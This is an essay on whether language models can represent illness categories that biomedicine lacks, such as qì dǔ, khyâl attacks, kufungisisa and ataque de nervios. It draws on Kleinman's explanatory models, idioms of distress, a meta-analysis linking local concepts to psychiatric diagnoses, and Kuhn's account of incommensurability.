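# Can language models represent illness categories that biomedicine does not share?

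## Background on illness categories and language models

An illness category is a named kind of illness that a community uses to explain, predict and treat suffering. Biomedicine, the medicine that modern medical schools teach, has categories such as asthma and major depressive disorder, which it explains as biological or psychiatric disorders. Other categories have no biomedical counterpart. For example, a Mandarin speaker might tell a chatbot that she has felt *qì dǔ* for some weeks. She may be describing grief, but a reader who knows only the literal translation, "blocked air", may suspect asthma or a stomach complaint.

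The phrase comes from a perspective article on older immigrants by Senyao Yu, Tania Rodriguez and Rachel Wu, which Sanford (2026) describes in *When a 'tired heart' gets lost in translation*. Yu had the idea while working on a project that coached older adults in English on tablets, where participants told research assistants about phrases the translation software could not handle. The three researchers review earlier literature and document no case in which a particular mistranslation harmed a patient, so the misreading of *qì dǔ* is plausible but not yet recorded.

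Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now answer messages like this one. Whether a model can answer in the woman's own terms depends partly on what it can learn from text and partly on what kind of thing those terms are, a question anthropologists and psychiatrists have studied since the 1970s.

### Disease, illness and explanatory models

Doctors and patients often have different things in mind when they talk about the same sickness. In *Culture, Illness, and Care*, Kleinman, Eisenberg and Good (1978) distinguish disease from illness. Disease is a malfunction of biological or psychophysiological processes. Illness is the trouble as the sufferer and those around them perceive it, explain it and live with it. The two do not correspond one to one. Similar damage to an organ can produce very different reports of pain, and the paper cites figures suggesting that about half of visits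 to the doctor concern complaints for which nobody can find a biological basis. It also cites an estimate that people manage 70 to 90 per cent of the episodes they recognise as sickness entirely outside formal health care. Someone who consults a chatbot at home is also outside formal health care, where neither the person nor the chatbot has to use diagnoses.

A study that Kleinman carried out at a healing shrine in Taiwan shows why the distinction matters. Of the 12 patients he managed to follow up, 10 called their treatment effective, although four of those 10 had little or no relief from their symptoms or had got worse. The two who called it a failure were the only ones with severe acute disorders, a kidney infection and a full depressive syndrome, both of which biomedicine could have cured. Twelve patients are too few to establish much.

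A patient's explanatory model is their account of one episode of sickness, and a clinician has to ask about it to find out how the patient understands the illness. In *Patients and Healers in the Context of Culture*, Kleinman distinguishes these models from general beliefs about health. For example, someone may believe that cold food is bad for the body and still blame this winter's exhaustion on a quarrel with a brother. Doctors also have explanatory models, which usually cover all or most of five aspects of an illness (cause, onset, workings, course and treatment), whereas patients and families concentrate on the aspects that trouble them most.

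Kleinman, Eisenberg and Good proposed eight questions to elicit the patient's model. Five of them follow the five aspects. The table rewords them and presents them alongside the case of a 33-year-old Cantonese-speaking man who came to Massachusetts General Hospital with tiredness, dizziness, weight loss and insomnia.

| Aspect | Question for the patient | The patient's case |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | What brought this on? | "Wind", which he believed he had caught after too much sex with prostitutes |
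| Onset | Why did it begin at that time? | It began two years earlier, on a trip to Hong Kong to find a wife |
| Workings | What is the sickness doing to you, and how? | A loss of blood and vital breath had left him "cold" and with "not enough blood", which also accounted for his fear and irritability |
| Course | How bad is it, and how long will it last? | It grew worse after his wife's second miscarriage and the loss of most of his savings |
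| Treatment | What treatment ought you to get? | Tonics to increase the blood, symbolically "hot" food and herbs; talk therapy would not help |

The other three questions concern what the patient most hopes to gain from treatment, what problems the sickness has caused, and what he or she fears most about it.

The man recovered completely on antidepressants. He thanked the psychiatrist but remained confident that he had no mental illness. He reasoned that antidepressants perhaps also work against wind disorders, or that the herbs he was also taking had helped. His reasoning is hard to fault on the evidence he had, because the recovery fits either model. The authors classed his disease as a depressive syndrome and his illness as a form of somatization, which means presenting distress through bodily complaints. Somatization is itself a biomedical interpretation, since the man did not think his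 bodily complaints expressed anything else.

Asking the woman with *qì dǔ* the same questions would do much to distinguish the possible interpretations. She might answer that the *qì dǔ* began the week of her sister's funeral, or that it comes on whenever she climbs stairs in cold air. She might also give both answers, since a bereaved woman can have asthma.

Kleinman later complained, with Benson (2006) in *Anthropology in the Clinic*, that clinicians treat an explanatory model as a measurement, like a haemoglobin level, and use it to end a conversation. The paper describes a Mexican man in California, himself HIV-positive, who was not bringing his HIV-positive son to the clinic regularly. The staff attributed this to a foreign understanding of the disease. An anthropologist found that he understood HIV almost completely but had no time because he drove a bus on late shifts for very low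 pay. Kleinman and Benson argue that clinicians should ask what this patient calls the problem, never what Mexicans call it.

Later interview studies support them. In *Explanatory models of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and depression among Afghan refugees*, Brea Larios, Sandal and colleagues (2022) gave 27 Afghans in Norway a story about a fictional person with symptoms of either PTSD or depression. Women tended to attribute the symptoms to domestic problems and the position of women, men more to the strain of adapting to Norway, and younger men mostly to traumatic events before and during flight. Explanatory models also change after contact with doctors. In *Culturally diverse families of young children with ASD in Sweden*, Zakirova-Engstrand, Hirvikoski and colleagues (2020) interviewed 17 parents of autistic children. The parents had first suspected medical conditions or something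 in the child's surroundings, but after the diagnosis they named genes, vaccinations and supernatural or religious causes. Both samples are small, but they are enough to rule out a single fixed account for each nationality that a clinician or program could look up.

### Idioms of distress and cultural concepts of distress

*Qì dǔ* may not be the name of an illness. It could instead be an "idiom of distress", a term the anthropologist Mark Nichter introduced in 1981, from fieldwork among high-caste women in South India, for the ways people in a given place express suffering. These idioms can be acts. Kaiser and Weaver (2019), in *Culture-bound syndromes, idioms of distress, and cultural concepts of distress*, recall one of Nichter's original examples, in which a wife serves lukewarm tea to her husband's guests after a marital quarrel, and the people present can understand her without a diagnosis.

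Nichter (2010), in *Idioms of Distress Revisited*, widened the definition to "socially and culturally resonant means of experiencing and expressing distress in local worlds". The word "experiencing" matters because Nichter accepts other researchers' warning that anyone who classifies a bodily complaint as metaphor will start to treat it as figurative and not genuine. In Sanford's report, Wu makes the same point about Chinese patients who speak of a tired heart and mean it as a description of what is happening in the body. So the gloss "she says blocked air but really means grief" may be almost as wrong as the gloss "asthma", because the blockage and the grief may be one event for the woman.

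Nichter also distinguishes idioms from cultural syndromes, which are widely recognised ailments with a typical form. The same complaint can be either. Some Indian women mention vaginal discharge as an accepted way to signal strain, while others suffer from it in silence because they fear neighbours will suspect infidelity. Biomedical words can also become idioms. People say "depression" or "PTSD" to convey how life is going, with or without a diagnosis. A listener therefore cannot tell from the vocabulary alone whether a speaker is using a biomedical category.

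Psychiatry's official vocabulary changed more slowly. The fourth edition of the American diagnostic manual, the DSM-IV of 1994, listed "culture-bound syndromes" in an appendix. Anthropologists objected that the list presented them as static curiosities, cut off from the places they came from. In the DSM-5 of 2013 the American Psychiatric Association, in the chapter *Cultural Formulation*, adopted the broader term "cultural concepts of distress". It covers three things:

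- syndromes, which are clusters of symptoms that a community recognises as a pattern;
- idioms of distress;
- explanations, or perceived causes.

The association said it made the change because cultural differences often lie in how people explain or experience distress rather than in unusual sets of symptoms, and because "culture-bound" exaggerates how local these concepts are. It also conceded that culture shapes every form of distress, including the disorders in the manual, and that many of the manual's diagnoses began as cultural syndromes.

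The concession is limited in practice. The manual's Cultural Formulation Interview, a set of 16 questions, directs the interviewer to adopt the patient's own word for the problem and keep using it. But the chapter also directs clinicians to determine whether the patient meets the criteria for a DSM-5 disorder, and then to add the cultural terms to the case formulation, where they may clarify otherwise confusing symptoms. The diagnosis therefore rests on the biomedical category, with the local one added as a supplement. A critic can fairly question this order, since the chapter itself says that a local concept will seldom match a single diagnosis.

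Kleinman coined the term "category fallacy" for applying a diagnosis from one culture to people in another without showing that it is valid there. A researcher would commit this fallacy by counting how many women with *qì dǔ* meet the criteria for depression and concluding from the count alone that they have depression.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model starts out as a program that predicts text. Its developers split a very large collection of writing into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of tokens, the program assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and slightly adjusts the program's billions of internal numbers to make that token more probable. After many repetitions, the model can continue a recipe, a legal contract or a medical history,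 because predicting such texts well requires learning a great deal about how their parts relate.

What a model can learn about *qì dǔ* depends on who has written about it and the contexts in which the phrase appears. Much of the English writing on local illness categories comes from psychiatrists and anthropologists, who tend to introduce a term alongside the diagnoses that resemble it. A model trained on that writing will probably learn to associate the two. Most of what families say about illness at home never reaches the training text, and everyday practices such as drinking lukewarm tea leave even less trace there.

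A language model represents pieces of text as embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often thousands long. Training arranges these lists so that texts the model treats as similar lie close together. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows in a space of many dimensions. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The model also adjusts each token's list based on the surrounding words, so the *dǔ* in *dǔchē*, a traffic jam, ends up with different numbers from the *dǔ* in *qì dǔ*. Closeness needs careful interpretation. If *qì dǔ* lies near "grief", the model may have learned how Mandarin speakers use the phrase, or the closeness may only reflect a few articles that print the two side by side.

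After this training, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then begin post-training, usually by giving the model sample conversations to imitate. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same message and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict these choices, and developers adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers higher. Other AI models following written guidelines now make some of the comparisons, and developers also train models on problems with checkable answers.

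Post-training strongly affects which of its possible answers a model gives. Suppose the people comparing answers to health questions prefer those that list warning signs and recommend a doctor. This preference is reasonable, since trouble with breathing, for example, can be an emergency. But the model may then learn to describe every complaint in biomedical terms, even those it could describe in other terms. The extent of this effect has to be tested, because it can't be determined from a description of the training.

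### Three senses of "represent"

The question whether a model can represent a category like *qì dǔ* runs together three different things.

A model *knows about* the category if it can state correct facts about it when asked. For example, if asked "What does *qì dǔ* mean?", it can answer that the phrase literally means "blocked air", draws on Chinese ideas that *qì* should flow through the body, and can convey grief or distress.

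*Competent use* means drawing the inferences that a competent local speaker would draw. The woman might add that the feeling started after her sister died, that it comes on when visitors ask how she is, and that her daughter keeps telling her to stop holding everything in. A competent speaker would probably connect these details, take the daughter's advice as a proposed treatment, and ask what the woman has been keeping to herself. The same speaker would also notice a mention of wheezing. A model that has just defined the category faultlessly might still fail to use it competently. It might file the death under "stress" and the blockage under "respiratory symptoms", then ask about allergies.

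*Default framing* is the set of categories a model uses when nobody tells it which to use. Another model might handle the longer message well when the user asks it to stay within her own understanding of the illness, but open with asthma, acid reflux and panic attacks when she sends only "I have been feeling *qì dǔ*". Such a model can work within her understanding but does not do so by default. Most people who write to a chatbot do not say which medical system to use, so they get the default framing.

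A model could also have a local default without the competence to support it. It could respond to every Mandarin speaker with talk of stagnant *qì* and a list of herbs, yet draw no sensible inference from anything the person went on to write. This would repeat the mistake of the clinic staff who decided in advance what a Mexican father must believe. In *EPA guidance on cultural competence training*, Schouler-Ocak, Zielke and colleagues (2026) report a similar criticism of psychiatric training, that courses meant to make clinicians sensitive to culture can end up stereotyping patients.

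Default framing also differs from the other two senses in having no single right answer. A biomedical opening suits a woman whose lips are turning blue, but not a woman who has just buried her sister and wants to talk about her. Evidence about one sense is also weak evidence about the others. An exam question on *qì* can test a model's knowledge of the category, but not which category the model uses by default, because the question already names one.

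## Field and clinical studies of how local and biomedical categories fail to match

To judge whether a model uses an illness category competently, a tester must know what people who live with the category infer from it. For a few categories, psychiatrists and anthropologists have recorded these inferences and counted how many sufferers meet criteria for a psychiatric diagnosis. Four they have studied closely are neurasthenia in China, khyâl attacks among Cambodians, kufungisisa in Zimbabwe and ataque de nervios among Latin Americans.

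### Neurasthenia in Hunan

*Shenjing shuairuo*, "weakness of the nerves", is a Chinese illness category with an American origin. The physician George Beard coined the English term, neurasthenia, in 1869 for a condition he saw in people worn down by city and industrial life. According to *Political Depression and the Afterlives of Neurasthenia*, an essay in the *Made in China Journal*, the diagnosis reached China in the early twentieth century, most likely through Japan. It may have caught on because it resembled *xu*, the "deficiency" of Chinese medicine. It was ubiquitous in Chinese clinics by 1980, the year American psychiatrists removed it from their manual. A local category can therefore be recent and imported, as long as doctors and patients in a place use it to explain what is wrong.

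The usual complaints were tiredness, dizziness, headache and poor sleep. *Cultural concepts of distress and psychiatric disorders* (Kohrt, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2014) summarises the local explanation that a disturbance of *qi* links social troubles to weakness and fatigue. Sufferers also fear the cold, because they expect it to make weak nerves worse.

Kleinman (1982), in *Neurasthenia and depression*, examined 100 patients diagnosed with neurasthenia at the psychiatric outpatient clinic of Hunan Medical College. He found that 87 met the criteria for major depressive disorder in the DSM-III, the American diagnostic manual published in 1980. Anxiety disorders were also frequent, and 44 patients had undiagnosed chronic pain. These groups overlap, so a patient the clinic diagnosed with one illness could have three or four disorders under the DSM-III.

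Kleinman then treated the depressed patients with antidepressants. He judged that 70 per cent improved substantially and 87 per cent at least somewhat. Fewer cut down on seeking help, and far fewer felt less impaired socially or found that their problems with work, family or school had eased. For three-quarters of the 100 patients, the social meaning and uses of the illness mainly concerned work, which a drug could not change.

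The result does not settle which category is correct. Someone who favours the biomedical diagnosis can say that the drugs relieved the disease and that problems in patients' lives take longer to resolve than symptoms, while someone who favours the local category can answer that those problems were why the patients sought help. A model's reply that "this is probably depression, and antidepressants often help" would have given most of these 87 people useful information about their symptoms, but it would have left out the patient's job, which a competent speaker would ask about next.

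### Khyâl attacks

In Khmer ideas of health, khyâl is a wind-like substance in the body. During a khyâl attack, a person has palpitations, feels unable to breathe and becomes dizzy. She may fear that the khyâl will burst the blood vessels in her neck or set her brain spinning.

The psychiatrist and anthropologist Devon Hinton has studied khyâl attacks among Cambodian refugees. His findings, which Kohrt and colleagues summarise, suggest how an attack builds up. A woman stands up, her blood pressure falls briefly and she feels dizzy. Because she has learned that dizziness can mean dangerous khyâl, she takes it as the start of an attack, and her fear then produces more of the sensations she is afraid of. Dizziness on standing also plays a part in the after-effects of trauma in this group, many of whom lived through the Pol Pot regime of 1975 to 1979.

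Lane and Smith (2018), in *Culture, Ageing and the Construction of Pain*, write that khyâl attacks appear to have no external trigger. This is compatible with Hinton's account if the trigger is a sensation inside the body. But such a trigger complicates the comparison with panic attacks, which khyâl attacks otherwise resemble. Kohrt and colleagues point out that a rule requiring panic attacks to be unprovoked would exclude Cambodian patients whose attacks begin with dizziness and the expectation of khyâl.

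The belief that wind is trapped also determines the treatment, which is to release it. A common Khmer method is coining, which means scraping the skin with the edge of a coin. Psychotherapy adapted for Cambodian refugees reduced khyâl attacks, and so did drug treatment. Kohrt and colleagues' pooled results contain no separate figure for how often people with khyâl attacks have any particular psychiatric disorder, so the degree of overlap is less clear than for neurasthenia.

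A model that can define khyâl could still misinterpret a message such as "I got up this morning and my neck went tight". A Khmer listener would probably understand that the speaker fears a catastrophe. Advice to drink more water and stand up slowly might be medically sensible but fail to address that fear.

### Kufungisisa and the Shona Symptom Questionnaire

Shona speakers in Zimbabwe use *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much", for both a symptom and a cause of illness. According to *"Thinking a Lot" Among the Khwe of South Africa*, Patel, Simunyu and Gwanzura were among the first to describe this double use in academic work. A woman who thinks too much about a debt shows distress, and the thinking may then cause pain or a feeling of pressure on the heart. English speakers normally treat rumination as a sign of depression, whereas in the Shona account it can also produce the illness.

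People attribute the thinking to different causes. *Still Standing Inside* (Claudius, Shino and colleagues, 2022) reports that depressed patients in Zimbabwe attributed it to supernatural causes or social pressures. In one of the studies that Kohrt and colleagues reviewed, about half of 302 people attending primary care in Zimbabwe attributed their illness to a spiritual cause. The remedy presumably depends on the cause. Settling a debt should help if the debt is causing the thinking, but a healer may be needed if the cause is an ancestor.

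Researchers in Zimbabwe also built a screening tool, the Shona Symptom Questionnaire, that includes local idioms of distress. Kohrt and colleagues judge that it adequately captures common mental disorders, including distress after childbirth, and covers the concerns of patients and traditional healers. *The integration of idioms of distress into mental health assessments and interventions*, a review of 29 papers, found moderate to high validity for measures that used local idioms, although the papers tended to describe their translation methods poorly.

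A question about thinking too much can pick out people with depression even if most Shona speakers do not mean depression by it, just as fever helps a doctor find malaria although "fever" does not mean malaria. In one study of 172 women in Zimbabwean townships, researchers asked women about their explanatory models only if a psychiatric interview had already identified them as cases, so the study could not show how many healthy women also think too much.

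### Ataque de nervios

In many Latin American communities, *nervios* ("nerves") ranges from mild to severe. The mildest form is being a nervous person, which is socially acceptable. Suffering from nerves is more serious, an *ataque de nervios* ("attack of nerves") is worse still, and in the most severe form a person may go mad. Some accounts hold that humiliation slowly wears away the mind, nerves and spirit, and can kill if help comes too late.

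An ataque de nervios usually follows a social shock, especially a dispute with someone close. People lose control and may shout, become violent, harm themselves or feel cut off from their surroundings. Kohrt and colleagues note that these features, and the relief some people feel afterwards, distinguish an ataque from a panic attack. The two share symptoms, and panic disorder is more common among people who have had an ataque. But nervios-related conditions are also associated with physical health problems and impaired functioning in people who have no psychiatric disorder.

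Ataques typically come before symptoms of depression and anxiety, so a first ataque may be an early warning. Psychotherapy adapted for Latina patients has reduced ataques. If a user writes that her mother had an ataque on Sunday, someone who understands the term would want to know what happened in the family that day. A model that translates the word as "panic attack" is likely to explain that such attacks often come without an obvious trigger and to suggest breathing exercises.

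### Four ways the categories come apart

One local term can cover several diagnoses, as neurasthenia did in Hunan and *crase* does in Sierra Leone. For *Expressions of psychological distress in Sierra Leone*, Horn, Sesay and colleagues (2020) asked 75 people to describe two acquaintances who had suffered emotionally, one who had recovered and one who had not. The researchers identified 30 signs of distress in the answers, then asked local informants to sort the signs into groups and name them. The only consistent name was *crase*, which covered signs of psychosis but also a wide range of others. A model therefore cannot translate *crase* correctly as any single diagnosis.

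**Local and biomedical categories can have different boundaries.** An ataque de nervios includes rage after a quarrel and excludes terror that comes from nowhere, whereas the definition of panic does nearly the opposite. The experience a local term describes may still occur in other groups. A study of American university students found that European Americans, who have no everyday name for the combination, also experienced anxiety and loss of control after interpersonal conflict.

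**A different cause usually calls for a different remedy.** Men with *dhat*, a South Asian condition, notice a whitish discharge in their urine and take it for semen. In Ayurvedic tradition, the body needs 40 meals to make a drop of blood and 40 drops of blood to make a drop of semen. In one treatment study, men who received counselling were far less likely to return for follow-up than men who received medication. Kohrt and colleagues infer that the men were dissatisfied with counselling, which is understandable if they believed they were losing a vital substance.

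**People can use a phrase to ask for help without naming a disorder.** Among the Khwe of South Africa, "thinking a lot" refers to personal and family troubles and to the unemployment and poverty that the whole community shares. Claudius and colleagues report that the researchers who studied the phrase warn against treating it as pathological. Clinicians can miss such a request. Lane and Smith describe a study in which researchers observed 142 consultations after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti and found that more than half of the idioms patients used concerned the head or the heart. The health workers treated the physical complaint and did not ask about the relatives and homes that people had lost.

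A bodily phrase sometimes describes a physical problem rather than an emotion. In rural Nepal, people complain of *jham-jham*, a numbness or tingling that is strongly associated with depression. When researchers checked for physical illness, they traced the complaint to bodily causes, commonly a lack of vitamin B12. A model trained to interpret every unusual sensation as sadness would have failed these patients as badly as the Haitian clinics failed theirs.

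### The case for universal disorders

Universalists in cultural psychiatry hold that the common mental disorders are the same everywhere, even though people describe and explain distress differently. *Cross-cultural factorial validation of the Clinical Interview Schedule* notes that international surveys have suggested this. The best evidence comes from studies that measure local categories and psychiatric disorders in the same people. Kohrt and colleagues found 45 such studies, with 18,782 participants, and pooled the comparable results.

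The studies report odds ratios. If 60 of 100 women with a local illness are depressed, and 20 of 100 women without it are, the odds of depression are 60 to 40 in the first group and 20 to 80 in the second. The odds ratio is then 6. A ratio of 1 would mean that the local illness had no connection with depression.

| Psychiatric category | Studies | Participants | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
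|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 4 | 1,246 | 10.10 (7.51–13.57) |
| Depression | 20 | 9,032 | 7.55 (6.69–8.52) |
| General psychological distress | 9 | 6,658 | 5.39 (4.71–6.17) |
| General anxiety | 16 | 8,211 | 5.06 (4.48–5.70) |
| Panic | 9 | 6,158 | 4.48 (3.77–5.32) |
| Somatoform disorders (bodily complaints with no known physical cause) | 7 | 3,268 | 2.68 (2.18–3.28) |

These strong associations show that the local categories are related to psychiatric disorders. The weakest association is with somatoform disorders, but we would expect it to be among the strongest if the local categories mainly reflected a habit of turning emotion into bodily complaints.

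But two categories can be this strongly associated and still often fail to match. In the invented example above, 40 of the 100 women with the local illness are not depressed. The real figure is similar. As Kohrt and colleagues define their measures, about 39 per cent of people who reported a local concept did not meet the criteria for depression.

The size of the association also depends on how researchers studied it. Odds ratios were about 16 points higher in studies meant to validate a psychiatric instrument, probably because researchers chose local concepts that already resembled the diagnosis. They were about 6 points higher when researchers used a symptom checklist to identify the local illness instead of asking people whether they had it. Studies of medium quality had odds ratios about 7 points lower than studies of very low quality, and no study was of high quality. Kohrt and colleagues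 suggest that better studies may describe the local concepts more accurately and so capture more of how they differ from psychiatric diagnoses.

The figure for general psychological distress is the most dependable because it was the only one that varied little between studies. People who report one of these concepts are much more likely to be distressed, whatever the concept and wherever they live. A model can therefore reasonably infer from the local term alone that someone may be suffering and worth asking about, but the term is much weaker evidence of a particular disorder.

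The review of "thinking too much" idioms by Kaiser and colleagues offers universalists another kind of evidence, since more than 130 studies from many parts of the world report some version of the phrase. Yet *"Thinking a Lot" Among the Khwe of South Africa* notes that few of those studies set out to examine it systematically. *Living a frozen life*, a study of asylum seekers in Sweden, cites the same review for the point that the phrase can accompany psychiatric illness or express ordinary suffering connected with a person's social position. Almost all the asylum seekers described overthinking while they waited for a decision. A phrase can be nearly universal because worry is nearly universal, even if the people who use it do not all have the same disorder.

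Research on trauma suggests that some parts of a disorder may be common to all people while others depend on where they live. Claudius and colleagues cite studies in which the symptoms of refugees from West and Central Africa fell into much the same groups as those of North Americans with PTSD. Avoidance of reminders is less consistent. Survivors of the South Asian tsunami, who lived in shelters near their ruined homes, did not show it. In Nepal, where avoiding the sites of atrocities is considered sensible, both healthy and impaired children stay away from them.

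### Depression as a culture-bound category

According to Lane and Smith, the anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere argued that many Western clinical concepts would look culture-bound from another culture's standpoint. One of his examples was semen loss, which is the basis of the illness category dhat. Suppose that a psychiatrist in Delhi draws up a checklist for dhat that includes weakness, weight loss and discoloured urine, and takes it to Chicago. Some Americans will have every item on the list, but hardly anyone would conclude that they have dhat, because nobody around them attaches that meaning to the signs. Obeyesekere thought that Western psychiatrists do the same when they apply their criteria for depression in other cultures. Sleeplessness and hopelessness occur everywhere, but only some cultures group them together as an illness. A Sri Lankan Buddhist, for example, may regard hopelessness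 as a true perception of the world.

Drug response is a poor guide to where one illness category ends and another begins. Drug treatment reduced khyâl attacks, much as the Cantonese patient in Massachusetts had supposed of his wind disorder. One can still object, with some force, that a diagnosis of depression can be used to predict outcomes, including who will improve on antidepressants, and that a checklist for dhat could not.

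Obeyesekere's point also applies to the instruments researchers use to find depression. White, Fay and colleagues (2022), in *Communication about distress and well-being*, examine a widely used American depression scale that asks whether people "could not shake off the blues". Researchers translated it for use in northern Uganda without publishing their wording. White and colleagues also observe that all nine cultural concepts in the DSM-5 glossary have names from languages other than English. A reader could easily conclude that culture shapes only the illness categories of people who speak other languages.

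Diagnoses can also change what they describe. After the Hunan study, many Chinese psychiatrists concluded that their profession had been misdiagnosing depression, although Kleinman had meant something more complicated. *Political Depression and the Afterlives of Neurasthenia* traces how leading psychiatrists then adopted the American categories, encouraged by drug companies among others, and how the public eventually adopted the idea of depression as well. The book *The Neurasthenia-Depression Controversy* argues that people come to fit the categories their culture makes prominent, partly through belief and expectation. If so, a survey that finds more depression in China today than in 1980 does not show that it was there all along under another name.

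The evidence does not fully support either side. The local categories are associated with diagnoses in the manual too strongly to be mere figures of speech, but too loosely to be local names for those diagnoses. Obeyesekere's argument shows that researchers who count symptoms outside the West can commit the category fallacy, not that depression is unreal there.

### Variation within cultures

Field researchers warn against treating any culture as uniform, and the interviews with Afghan refugees in Norway support that warning. Chentsova-Dutton and Maercker (2019), in *Cultural Scripts of Traumatic Stress*, imagine three bereaved Chinese people. One cleans the family grave and makes offerings, another visits the grave but makes none, and a third rejects the rituals altogether. All three could describe the traditional ritual accurately. What people know to be customary can therefore differ from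 what they believe or do themselves, and from what most people around them do. Written sources probably describe custom better than they describe what people actually believe or do, so a model trained on them may predict that everyone follows the custom.

Communities can also disagree about who has an illness. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, researchers asked local informants to identify new mothers with *maladi ya souci*, a "syndrome of worry". Of the 91 women the informants named, only 41 said they had it. Of the 42 women the informants thought did not have it, 22 disagreed. Kohrt and colleagues remark that the informants did no better than chance. In Sierra Leone, Horn and colleagues found no agreed local categories for milder distress, only many overlapping signs and words. For some conditions, then, competent speakers may not share a single usage against which to judge a model's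 answer.

Differences between generations are well documented in China. Middle-class and younger people now talk more openly about their feelings, and since 2019 some have used "political depression" for the despair and exhaustion they blame on politics. An older patient who complains of weak nerves and a student who says she is politically depressed may both be describing the effects of public life, though the patient uses a discarded medical term and the student a current one. Claudius and colleagues report that Oshiwambo speakers in Namibia traditionally attributed *eemwengu*, "madness", to witchcraft, curses or trouble with ancestors, whereas more recent explanations include stressful events.

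Migration also changes the categories. Kohrt and colleagues found stronger links between local concepts and psychiatric disorders in the Americas than in Africa or Asia. Most of the participants in the Americas were immigrants in the United States, and Kohrt and colleagues suggest that migrants may adopt the host country's ideas of mental illness. Other researchers had already offered this explanation for Vietnamese immigrants in Australia. A survey of 2,554 Latinos in the United States found different results on ataques for Puerto Ricans, Cubans and Mexicans, so national origin matters even within one host country.

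There is less evidence on education. Kohrt and colleagues list education, internet use and access to health care among the factors that could distort comparisons. Horn and colleagues left mental health professionals out of their informant interviews because professionals tend to answer from their training. The same concern applies when choosing people to judge a model's answers, because a psychiatrist and a market trader in Sierra Leone may not mean the same thing by *crase*.

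## Theories of meaning and tests of models' internal representations

Local speakers do not always agree on what an illness term covers, so researchers need an account of what its meaning consists of before they can test whether a model represents it. One account from anthropology describes meaning in a way similar to how language models store words.

### Meaning as a network of associations

In 1977 the anthropologist Byron Good, one of Kleinman's co-authors on *Culture, Illness, and Care*, published a study of "heart distress", a folk illness in Iran. Good argued that medical theory left out how people use such a term with one another, since it commonly treated an illness term as a label for a natural disease and explained the term by finding the disorder it refers to. He located the meaning of "heart distress" in a semantic network, the words, situations and feelings that usually "run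 together" for people in one society. He also held that people make this meaning by using the term. A woman who tells her family that her heart is distressed is letting them know what kind of strain she is under and opening a negotiation about relief. Kleinman tied his explanatory models to Good's semantic networks.

Embeddings depend on a similar idea, which linguists call the distributional hypothesis. It holds that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. If Mandarin writers mention *qì dǔ* alongside funerals, quarrels and things left unsaid, a model will probably place the phrase near those topics, even without a definition of the disorder it names.

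In both accounts, the pattern of relations matters more than any single word. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compares how three language models encode the same concepts and reports that they agree more on how the concepts relate to one another than on the words that express them. For each concept, the researchers listed the 20 words that each model's internal representation promoted most strongly. Two models' lists typically shared about one word, which is well above chance. Still, a tester who judged a model's grasp of a concept from such a list could easily be misled.

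Good's networks only partly resemble embeddings, because his networks contain experiences and feelings, whereas a text contains only what somebody wrote about them. A model can learn from text that Khmer families treat khyâl by coining, but it is much less likely to learn how a grandmother decides that a dizzy spell needs coining, because people who know this have little reason to write it down.

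The similarity between two terms' embeddings also doesn't show how the things they name are related. For example, a debt can cause *kufungisisa*, which can cause pressure on the heart. Cosine similarity gives each pair of terms a single number that is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish a cause from an effect or a remedy. The model may well have learned these differences and use them when it writes a reply, but a test that measures only distance would not detect this.

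Good was also describing associations shared by the members of one society, whereas a model's training text mixes their writing with that of outsiders.

### Learning a category without translating it

If meaning lies in a network, a term may have no translation because no word in the other language has the same network. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn met this problem as a graduate student in the 1940s, when passages in Aristotle's physics looked like nonsense to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* recounts that the passages made sense once he saw that Aristotle's word for "motion" also covered growth and decay.

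Kuhn later traced such difficulties to the way theories sort things into kinds. People learn the terms for kinds in sets, so nobody masters "liquid" without "solid" and "gas". Within one scheme, two kinds can share members only if one contains the other. Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet and the earth as something else, while Copernicus did the reverse. "Planets orbit the sun" is therefore incoherent in Ptolemy's vocabulary. Adding Copernicus's "planet" would not help, because the two kinds called "planet" would share some members without either containing the other.

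Some episodes could count as both an ataque de nervios and a panic attack, while others fit only one of the two, and this kind of overlap violates Kuhn's principle. Kuhn was writing about scientific theories, so applying his account to illness terms extends it, but there is a precedent. In 1935 the bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck, who influenced Kuhn, called an old concept of disease incommensurable with the newer one that replaced it.

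The philosophers Donald Davidson and Hilary Putnam objected that Kuhn seemed to refute himself by explaining Aristotle's concepts in modern English while claiming that modern English cannot express them. Melogno (2020) describes how Kuhn responded in 1983 by distinguishing interpretation from translation. Kuhn had earlier compared scientists on either side of a revolution to separate language communities whose members work to become translators, a metaphor that *Kuhn on Translation* (2024) examines. He came to think that these scientists and later historians learn a language instead of translating. A bilingual historian who keeps the two vocabularies apart can teach a reader what Aristotle meant by "motion" over several pages, although no English word is equivalent to it.

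A model might likewise use khyâl competently without being able to translate it into English. Part of that competence would be keeping such terms separate from biomedical ones. A model would fail to do this if it accepted a woman's account of her mother's ataque and then told her that such attacks come without warning, which is a feature of panic disorder.

A fluent translation can also hide a loss of meaning. *Translating the Untranslatable* (2026) distinguishes words for things that another culture lacks from words whose translations seem valid but lose a nuance. For example, English translates several Chinese words as "uncle". Few readers would mistake "wind" for a full translation of *khyâl*. "Thinking too much" is a riskier translation of *kufungisisa* because it looks complete but omits the idea that thinking can make a person ill.

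### Whether competence needs a body or a community

Kuhn's account also suggests an objection to the claim that a language model could learn such a category. He held that people learn the terms for kinds through experience, by applying them to situations. In *Kuhn's Structure Revisited*, Kindi connects this with Wittgenstein's view that words get their meaning within a form of life, which consists of the activities their users share. A language model has never felt dizzy or quarrelled with a relative, and it takes no part in these shared activities.

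It is unclear whether using a word competently requires a body. A Khmer speaker who has never had a khyâl attack can use the term correctly to describe a cousin's attack, and people blind from birth use colour words sensibly. The comparison with a model is imperfect, because these speakers have bodies and the Khmer speaker has felt fear. But other people judge these speakers' competence by what they say and infer, without first asking what they have felt.

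Language models' lack of a community seems to me more serious than their lack of a body, if only because communities correct their members.

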